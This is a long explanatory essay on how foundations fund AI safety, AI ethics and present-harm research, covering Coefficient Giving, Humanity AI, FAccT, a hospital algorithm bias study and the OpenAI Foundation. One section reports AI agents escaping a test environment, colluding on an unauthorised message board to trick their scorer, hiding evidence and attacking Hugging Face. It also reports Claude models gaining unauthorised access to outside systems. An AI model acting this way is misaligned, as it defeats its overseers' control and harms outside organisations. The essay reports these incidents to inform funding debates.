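Nearly a third of the grant is conditional, but the announced conditions concern Resolution's ability to use the money, not what it discovers. That is defensible for basic research, where a funder can't specify the discovery in advance. It also makes failure hard to recognise, because Resolution could meet its aim either by making progress on alignment or by finding evidence of why alignment is hard. Success would be much easier to judge for Laude's proposed prize for raising workers' pay.

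Resolution is part of a wider expansion. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. It says it is expanding because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and organisations need time to grow before a possible wave of new donations. It still doesn't put future risks ahead of everything else. It announced that its largest grant ever, $212 million, would pay for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

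### How much of the money comes from one funder

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders and counts only their AI safety work, which here includes governance and training as well as technical research. These are its figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars, with the four smallest funders combined:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
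| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four others | 7 | 33 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |
| **Coefficient's share** | **72%** | **54%** |

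The shares are rough. Coefficient's figure for 2025 is the sum of two of its public grant lists, so it differs from the $351 million above. Astralis gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and if it gave all of that in 2025, Coefficient's share would drop to about 69%. Most of the 2026 column consists of plans and estimates. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess based on $130 million of grants that the foundation was finalising in June, and Longview's figure comes from hiring material that it has since taken down. Money committed in 2026 may also be spent over several years.

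The totals may count some money twice, because funders give to each other's programmes. Moskovitz also provides $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and is among the donors to Lightcone Commons, so the field depends on his fortune somewhat more than Coefficient's share suggests. The totals also leave out government funding and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

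If these estimates are roughly right, the field's philanthropic income will more than triple in a year. In the simple model above, where a grant's value depends on how much it adds in proportion to existing funding, each extra dollar would then do less than a third as much good as before. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion a year, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy. It would be five to eight times as large as the 2026 total. AI safety still receives much less than climate change, but neglectedness is a weaker argument for funding it than it was.

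### Why pay before the disaster

The main argument for the future-risks framing is that some mistakes may be permanent. When software discriminates against job applicants, a court can order compensation and a company can change the software, although many victims never see either remedy. Neither would be possible after a catastrophe that killed most people or left an AI system permanently out of human control. Society usually makes technology safer by learning from accidents, and that method fails if people cannot recover from the first serious one.

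Another reason to start early is that fundamental research can take decades to produce a usable technique, and training researchers takes years. Funders who wait until a crisis begins can hire experienced researchers only if someone has already funded their earlier years in the field. In 2019 Coefficient supported the programme that became ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS), which has since trained hundreds of people.

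Commercial incentives are also weak for some of this work, such as publishing data that help outsiders judge the whole industry. This is partly why Coefficient funds Epoch AI, which tracks computing power and AI capabilities. Berger makes a similar argument about Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he calls this kind of safety infrastructure a public good that would clearly not exist without philanthropy.

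### Four objections

Critics object that the probabilities behind this case cannot be measured, so a funder can justify almost anything by multiplying a small guess by an enormous loss. Karnofsky acknowledged that his estimates were highly debatable, but replied that philanthropy should take risks on unlikely but very important outcomes. He also preferred work that would be useful under many different assumptions. His reply is a fair one, because a funder who refuses to name a probability still acts as if it were low or high. But his 10% was only the chance that transformative AI would arrive. A funder also has to estimate the chance that it would cause a catastrophe and how much a grant would reduce that chance. Rapid progress since 2016 has made the 10% look reasonable, or even too low, but it is little evidence of how much a grant would reduce the risk. Berger accepts that grants aimed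 at global catastrophes offer little chance to learn from results.

Another worry is that a field dependent on one donor takes on that donor's errors and preferences. Coefficient largely agrees. It admits that it was slow to recognise how much AI progress had raised the value of technical safety research, and was glad that the smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already acted. It also says that outside donors can usually find grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones, partly because Good Ventures turns down some good opportunities, such as grants to certain conservative policy groups. Coefficient said this to encourage other donors to give, but it also shows what the field loses when one donor's preferences matter so much. Many grantees want most of their money to come from other funders, but Resolution had none when it started.

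More donors may not bring more independence from AI companies. The largest newcomer in Manifund's list is the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mainly a stake in OpenAI, and much of the expected new money belongs to people who own shares in Anthropic. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* concludes that a fall in AI share prices would also cut the budget for scrutinising AI companies. To avoid profiting from the policies they fund, Coefficient and Good Ventures by default donate any equity from their own investments in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, but this doesn't address the interests of future donors.

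The funder also belongs to a fairly closed community. Its founders and early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and reason. Karnofsky worried about an "echo chamber". To test his views, his team asked 35 AI researchers outside its circle to talk and spoke to 25, who were less hostile than he had expected. However, a few prominent researchers whom the team thought likely to be sceptical declined. Berger now replies that many staff come from outside effective altruism, but his example is a vaccine developer, which is weak evidence about the AI team.

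The 2025 call was open to newcomers, but its staff acknowledged that the topics leaned towards areas they already knew. Since then, Coefficient has changed its process so that a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Speed is valuable if time is short, but it gives sceptics fewer chances to object. Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, is at least from outside the usual circle.

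The remaining objection is that safety research helps companies build and sell stronger AI. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security, some at AI companies, and Coefficient presents jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind as a sign of success. A critic could call the programme free recruitment for some of the world's richest companies. The best reply is that a safety technique prevents accidents only if the companies building AI use it, which takes skilled people. But that doesn't show that charity has to pay to train them, and Laude's test for self-driving cars, whether industry would pay anyway, applies here too.

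The objection is stronger for some projects than others. Better methods for steering a model also make it a better product, whereas tests for hidden dangerous behaviour mostly reveal problems. Theorem, which develops tools for checking AI-written code, began as a research non-profit with Coefficient's support and is now a start-up, so investors evidently saw a market. Resolution promises to avoid large training runs, which limits its direct contribution to stronger models, but its methods for automating research might still help people who want to build them.

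### What the 2026 break-ins change

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Until then, sceptics could say that no AI system had escaped its developers' control in a way that mattered. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 joined the attack.

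The agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the agents tried to hide evidence of cheating and that OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week later.

In September, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found the first three by searching roughly 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have reached the internet. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a wider search of 481 million records found no cases beyond these four. Such incidents are therefore rare among Anthropic's tests, but the OpenAI case shows that one incident can involve hundreds of agents.

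These events make part of the future-risks case much less speculative. Karnofsky's system that tampers with its own score was hypothetical in 2016, and ten years later hundreds of agents attacked a real company while trying to do something similar. Open Philanthropy's staff had also chosen relevant problems before this evidence existed, asking in their 2025 call for research on AI systems that collude against oversight, communicate in ways people can't read, or deceive those who grade them.

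The incidents are weaker evidence for permanent catastrophe. The OpenAI agents were pursuing a better test result, not power, and investigators could reconstruct much of what they had done. Test conditions also mattered. OpenAI had given its agents an unusually large amount of computation and some problems that may have been impossible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in the first three Claude incidents the models were deliberately run without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and that an outside test environment was misconfigured.

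Ross McKerchar (2026), in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, sees a failure of containment that established security practice could address. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Both can be right, because better isolation might have prevented these break-ins but wouldn't explain why so many agents joined in or ensure that stronger ones behave better.

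The two readings would lead a funder to make different grants. Companies now have strong commercial and legal reasons to pay for secure test environments, so charity probably adds little there. They have less reason to pay for independent investigations or for basic research on why models cheat. The Hugging Face inquiry supports Coefficient's argument about lead time, because Redwood already had people who could do the work. It also shows a drawback of concentrated funding, because some of the best evidence for Coefficient's priorities comes from an organisation that depends on its grants. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November and later won more than $70 million over two years. OpenAI's report confirms the central facts, which makes the conflict of interest less troubling in this case.

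The break-ins also make it harder to separate future risks from present harms, since an attack on a real company is an immediate harm. But work on future risks may still distract from discrimination or surveillance, as critics charge, because those are different harms with different victims.

### A health call that is not "AI for good"

In 2026 Coefficient also asked for proposals on large changes from AI that would fall short of catastrophe. *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* offered $10–30 million for work on how advanced AI could affect health and incomes, particularly among the world's poor. Coefficient said the call was not geared to "AI for good" projects, which use AI directly in fields such as medicine, education or farming, though it continues to fund some of those through its regular grants.

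Coefficient's call was for projects that prepare countries for AI's effects. If AI made it possible to design many new medicines in a few years, poorer countries would need clinical trials, regulators and distribution systems that could keep up. Laude might fund a tool that discovers a drug, whereas Coefficient would fund the agency that has to approve it. Other suggested projects address the jobs and tax revenue that countries could lose if they rely on exporting call-centre and software work and AI takes it over. These include research on taxes that depend less on wages, regular surveys of workers in exposed industries, and help for governments redesigning cash payments to the poor.

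Applicants had to meet a version of the same three criteria. Their work had to address a major effect of transformative AI, be unlikely to happen as soon or as well without the grant, and have a good chance of producing something useful on time. Coefficient was very unlikely to fund research without a clear path to practical use. It preferred to support people and new organisations rather than pay for academic papers planned in advance.

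Job losses, which Karnofsky had ranked below misuse and accidents, thus received their own funding, though even $30 million is only about 3% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Projects on harms from present systems could also qualify, but on narrower terms. One suggested project would help regulators in poorer countries oversee automated hiring. A team could also apply to audit biased hiring software in Chicago, since the call was open to work on rich countries, but it would have to explain how the audit related to a world transformed by AI.

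## Humanity AI and FAccT: putting present harms first

Humanity AI is a coalition of ten American foundations that wants ordinary people to have more say over how AI affects their work, education and culture. An organisation that wants to audit biased hiring software can apply to it without explaining how the audit relates to a world transformed by AI. Researchers who study such effects of AI often publish at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), an annual meeting of the Association for Computing Machinery. Both prioritise people whom AI already affects, but FAccT exists to publish research, whereas Humanity AI's first open call ruled out proposals that were mainly research.

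### Ten foundations and $500 million

Humanity AI's members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. In October 2025 they promised $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. They chose five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and economy, and security. Security includes holding companies to high standards for driverless cars and automated loan decisions, but the members did not mention loss of control over AI.

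The coalition objects both to AI's harms and to who makes the decisions about it. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said the stakes were too high to leave those decisions to a handful of companies. According to The Star's *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence with US$500mil* (2025), the foundations want to reduce developers' influence over how AI evolves.

Over five years, $500 million is $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Some of the money will go to subjects that have little to do with discrimination or job loss. Each foundation supports a shared fund and also makes its own grants in the five areas. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists eight of these separate grants, and $3 million of the $10 million is for work on national security and geopolitics.

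The shared fund made its first grants in May 2026. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten organisations that received $500,000 each, including TechEquity, which tries to hold the technology industry accountable, and the Pulitzer Center, which helps journalists report on AI. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, which will begin by bringing communities together in libraries. Most of this money supports policy work, advocacy, journalism and public discussion rather than technical research.

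The remaining $10 million was for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) announced in September. It covered education, labor and economy, and the humanities, arts and culture. Projects had to be "community-led", which Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) defines as having the people most affected by the technology set the goals, shape the approach and drive the work. In an eligible project, teachers might hold an assembly to write rules for AI in schools, or workers might challenge AI surveillance by their employer. Audits and datasets also qualified if the community led them. Grants could range from $75,000 to $1 million, so the call could fund between 10 and 133 projects.

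This almost reverses Laude's eligibility rules, under which a computer scientist has to lead and a union can at most help. Here a union could lead and hire the computer scientist. The union is more likely than the computer scientist to know which software its members work under and what remedy they would accept. But a university team with a sound study and no community partner would have to look elsewhere for funding.

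### FAccT's evidence and its sponsors

FAccT first met in New York in 2018, according to Wikipedia's *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency*. In its ninth year, it met in Montréal and drew scholars from computer science, law, the social sciences and the humanities, according to the UT Austin School of Information's *iSchool researchers bring open source AI fairness and accountability ACM FAccT 2026* (2026).

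FAccT's call for papers invites audits of data, models and working systems for any "adverse impacts" on individuals, groups or society, using quantitative or qualitative methods. It also welcomes studies of people's experiences with AI. Both interviews with people who lost their benefits and statistical tests of the software that rejected them can therefore count as evidence.

Authors of the 2026 papers named a main focus for each, and FAccT (2026) published the counts:

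| Main focus | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 | 35% |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 | 24% |
| Power and practice | 40 | 12% |
| System development and deployment | 32 | 10% |
| Law and policy | 30 | 9% |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 | 9% |

Companies whose products these researchers audit have also helped pay for the conference. Google, Facebook and DeepMind were early sponsors, alongside foundations including MacArthur. Sponsors paid into a general fund and had no say in the programme.

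That rule did not prevent a dispute in 2021. Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, about three months after her co-lead, Timnit Gebru, left. A little over a week later, VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* reported that FAccT had suspended Google's sponsorship. Michael Ekstrand, one of the organisers, said the executive committee thought having Google as a sponsor that year would be against the conference's interests. Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit* reported that academics were also urging universities and other conferences to rethink their ties with Google.

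Putting sponsors' money in a general fund can stop a sponsor from choosing papers, but it leaves open whether a conference on accountability should accept money from a company accused of forcing out researchers in that field. Some critics compared company funding of AI ethics to tobacco industry funding of health research.

The executive committee later commissioned Barocas and Hildebrandt to review the policy (*FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, 2023). FAccT still takes outside money. Its *Sponsorship Policy* explains that sponsors help cover the cost of holding the conference both online and in person, which reduces financial barriers for participants, but it acknowledges concerns about independence and legitimacy. Refusing sponsorship could exclude the people with the least money, including community groups that FAccT particularly needs to hear from.

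Disclosure is another safeguard. FAccT's *Funding Sources Disclosure*, a rule for the 2023 conference, required authors to name their funders and state what part each had played in designing the study, analysing the data, approving the manuscript and deciding to submit it. Authors disclosed this only in the final version, because reviewers were not supposed to know who had written a paper, so readers could take a conflict of interest into account but reviewers couldn't. Disclosure also doesn't reveal which studies were never written because no sponsor wanted them, a problem close to Bak-Coleman's worry about Laude.

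### How a health algorithm passed over Black patients

A famous study of medical software shows what research on present harms can achieve. Many American health systems offer very sick patients extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because this help is expensive, they use commercial software to select patients. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

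They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score. It automatically identified the top 3% for the programme and referred the rest of the top 45% to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. Outside researchers usually have to guess how commercial software works, but this team had the software's input data, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records.

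Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the scores did not accurately reflect need. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The software did not use race. Its makers designed it to predict the next year's medical costs, which it did about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But cost is a poor measure of need when some people get less care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including transport, childcare, discrimination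 and mistrust of doctors.

Suppose two patients have the same illness, but one sees a specialist every month and the other can't get time off work for appointments. Ranking patients by predicted cost, even with perfect predictions, puts the first patient higher, so the extra help goes to the person who already gets more care.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

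That simulation measures the gap but doesn't show what a hospital could achieve with a new program. To test something more practical, the team trained three algorithms on two-thirds of the data and tried them on the remaining third. One predicted total costs, the second avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the algorithm predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

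Patients selected by predicted illness accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those selected by predicted cost. A hospital that mainly wanted to find its most expensive patients might therefore keep predicting cost. But these programmes work mostly by preventing medical crises, and they increase some other kinds of spending.

Leaving the final decision to doctors was a weak safeguard, because they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the figure to 29.2%.

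### The case for starting with present harms

Obermeyer's team measured the harm, identified the group that suffered it, found the cause and tested a remedy, all without having to guess the probability of a disaster. Funders can rarely get such results from research on future catastrophes. The remedy was simple because it required a different prediction target rather than a new kind of AI. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that the team later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate.

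There is also a moral argument for putting present harms first. The patients were already missing out on care and deserved help whether or not AI later becomes dangerous in other ways. A funder that waits for a larger threat leaves them without that help.

The same study shows a weakness in letting communities set the whole agenda. Patients could not see one another's scores, and many did not know that such software existed, so a patients' group would have had little reason to ask for this research. Humanity AI would probably have rejected the study under its open call anyway, because health was not one of the three areas and no community led the work. A funder of this kind of work needs both affected people, who know about problems that researchers overlook, and researchers with access to hidden data, who can find problems that nobody has recognized.

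### Late, hard to build, and blind to rare disasters

Audits of working systems usually come late. The hospital's data began in 2013, but the article appeared in 2019, too late to restore the nursing care and appointments that patients had missed.

The finding could still protect later patients. Predicting costs was standard across the industry, and the Society of Actuaries had used it to judge the accuracy of ten leading algorithms. A hospital can now ask what a program predicts before buying it. Obermeyer and colleagues expect similar problems wherever an organisation uses predicted risk to decide who gets help. Such findings protect people better against harms that resemble old ones than against new kinds of failure.

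Fairness is also hard to engineer because its definitions conflict. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) describes several. Demographic parity requires a program to select the same share of each group, while equal opportunity requires it to select the same share of the qualified people in each group.

Suppose 50 of 100 patients in one neighbourhood need help, and 20 of 100 in another. A hospital program that makes no mistakes selects exactly those 70 people. It satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity, because it selects 50% of patients in one neighbourhood and 20% in the other. With the same 70 places, demographic parity would require 35 patients from each neighbourhood, so the hospital would have to refuse 15 people who need help and accept 15 who don't.

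Even after someone chooses a definition, the bias may be hard to fix. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* that attempts to remove bias by modifying medical algorithms have had mixed success and involved trade-offs. FAccT's programme leans towards finding problems rather than fixing them, with 115 papers mainly on evaluation and 32 on building or deploying systems. However, an evaluation can include a remedy, as Obermeyer's did.

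The best reply is that the hard part is often a decision about goals, which engineers should not make alone. Once a hospital decides to look for illness instead of cost, the programming is routine. In other cases, it may be best not to build a system at all. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, argue that more accurate crime prediction would leave many ethical problems of criminal justice unsolved, and might hide them.

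Rare disasters are a more serious problem for the framing. A type of disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 90% chance of not appearing in ten years of records. A funder that requires documented victims would not fund work on it until it happened.

Supporters can answer that severe risks often begin with familiar failings, such as careless design, reckless use and weak regulation, so work on those failings reduces both present harms and severe risks. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Argument from Human Frailty and accept that it is right about many serious risks. But somebody still has to study catastrophes to learn which failings matter most, and with a superintelligent AI, people might not get a second chance.

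How much this matters depends largely on predictions. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Funders probably face the same question, though the study covered only podcast guests. Someone who expects every failure to be recoverable can reasonably wait for evidence of harm.

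Those who focus on present harms still have to choose whose harms to address. Humanity AI's open call is only for communities in the United States. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither a focus on immediate harms nor the debate between utopia and catastrophe captures what AI may do to the global South. It cites misinformation in Kenya that predates language models.

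### The distraction argument

Some critics who want more attention for present harms also argue that concern about future catastrophe takes attention or money away from them. This claim is known as the distraction argument. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) examines this passage. Gebru has called talk of existential risk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

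Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from such statements in roughly this form:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets AI companies turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
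3. Therefore, discussion of existential risk distracts from the harms AI causes today.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Technology executives already had power, and industries such as tobacco have usually played down their risks, not exaggerated them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

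They also reject the assumption that the amount of attention is fixed, since worry about one danger of AI may lead people to think about others. They concede some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data may help with discrimination but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

Their criticism weakens the argument but relies on selected examples. Newsom's decisions show that a politician can act on present harms during a debate about catastrophe, though not whether he would have done more without that debate. One of the seven authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer.

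"Distraction" can mean that people worry less about present harms, that the media cover them less, or that funders spend less on them. Any of these could happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### What the survey experiments tested

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether these narratives distract individuals from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

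Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks, others read about immediate risks or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

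Headlines about existential risk did affect people. They raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument were right about individuals, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Compared with the control group, they changed as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
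|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's ability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Only the first result is significant by that standard, and its direction is the opposite of what distraction would produce.

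The fall in perceived impact in the second experiment just misses the threshold, so it is worth taking seriously. But the third experiment, which was larger, found no such fall. Its estimate was +0.11 points on a ten-point scale, and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make Americans worry less about discrimination or job loss, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of exposure. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas a funder with one grant left has to choose between them.

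### Media attention and money

The experiments could not test whether the media shift their attention, because the researchers chose the headlines. To test this, researchers could count articles about both kinds of risk over several years and check whether coverage of discrimination fell when an outside event increased coverage of catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had grown or held steady as interest in existential risk rose. Searches reflect what readers want to know, which may differ from what editors publish. ChatGPT also probably increased interest in both subjects, which could have hidden a small shift from one to the other.

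Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether worry about catastrophe takes money away from work on present harms either. Grunewald found that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding, but they might have received more if donors had been less worried about catastrophe. The creation of Humanity AI suggests that this worry has not displaced all funding for present harms, because ten foundations promised $500 million, mostly for present concerns, while spending on AI safety was growing fast.

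Whether AI safety plausibly draws money away from work on present harms depends on where that money would otherwise have gone. If Dustin Moskovitz stopped paying for AI safety, Coefficient would be more likely to spend the money on malaria or farm animals than on audits of hiring software. The British AI Security Institute's decision to leave bias out of its remit is a more likely case of displacement, because a public body with one budget and a limited staff has to choose more directly between the two. Safety papers have grown relative to ethics papers at conferences, but this is harder to interpret because newcomers could have joined safety without anyone leaving ethics.

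## The OpenAI Foundation: one funder with both agendas

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that governs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. It says its work is to use AI to help solve hard problems and to prepare for the challenges that advanced AI brings. One board therefore decides how to divide the money between benefits and risks.

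### A very large fortune and a much smaller flow of grants

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, leaving the foundation with about 26% of a new for-profit company. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's first tax filing since then. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. It is now the largest American charity by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

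The foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for work on reducing AI's risks. In December 2025, The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* noted that the foundation had not said how quickly it would give the money away. In March 2026, the board's chair, Bret Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year.

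A commitment is a promise to spend, an approval is a decision to make a grant, and a payment is money that has reached the recipient. The foundation's figures for the three are very different. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news item on the same tax filing, reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in the eight months to early December and paid out several hundred million. Taylor's target has been met early if "invest" means approve, but probably not if it means pay.

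The OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion in eight months, which comes to $1.5 billion a year. At that rate, approving the full $25 billion would take about 17 years, and longer in practice, because some of the approved money is for jobs and community programmes that the $25 billion does not cover. The foundation is not legally a private foundation. If it were, American law would generally require it to distribute about 5% of its investment assets each year, or over $8 billion. Its giving has still grown greatly since 2024, when it was $7.6 million, according to Almeida (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation Just Pledged $1 Billion in Grants*.

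### What the programmes pay for

Jacob Trefethen, who previously oversaw more than $500 million of science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, runs the life sciences programme. It began with Alzheimer's disease. Over 100 Alzheimer's drugs have entered clinical trials since 2000, and almost all failed or had unwanted side effects. In *AI for Alzheimer's*, Trefethen argues that AI may cope better with the disease's many interacting causes. Grants to six institutions will support laboratory experiments, AI-designed drugs, new diagnostic markers and trials of treatments whose patents have expired, such as a shingles vaccine. Companies have little reason to run those trials, since a rival could sell the same product afterwards.

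The second health programme fits the public-goods framing more closely. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) argues that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. One grantee, CTD Commons, will try to obtain and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs. These files contain records of animal tests, manufacturing details and letters from the US regulator, little of which appears in journals. The argument is convincing for these files because a company that has abandoned a drug gains nothing by helping competitors avoid its mistakes. Another grantee, OpenADMET, will produce data on how the body absorbs and distributes drugs, then hold open contests to predict the results.

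The University of North Carolina will measure which targets appear on the surface of tumour cells and how strongly patients' immune systems react to them. Designers of personalised cancer vaccines currently have to infer much of this from genetic sequences. ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant* (2026) reports that the university's cancer center received $40 million. That is nearly a third of the money announced for public data. None of Laude's 18 milestones had a dataset as its main product, so this programme fills a gap they left.

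Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads AI resilience. OpenAI's early team thought that making AI beneficial depended mainly on technical alignment, but Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, now considers alignment only one part of the problem. He compares AI with electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers, testing laboratories and building codes. The programme has four areas:

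- preventing and detecting engineered pandemics
- protecting critical computer systems, especially those whose owners cannot afford strong defences
- keeping AI models truthful, reliable and under human control
- studying how AI affects young people

The work on young people belongs mainly to the immediate-harms framing, while loss of control and engineered pandemics belong to the future-risks framing. Discrimination, surveillance and electricity use have no area of their own. Fortune (2026) observed that the foundation announced its plans while communities worried about data centres' effect on electricity bills and lawsuits alleged that chatbots had worsened mental health crises. The research on young people may help with the mental health problem, but none of the four areas deals with electricity bills.

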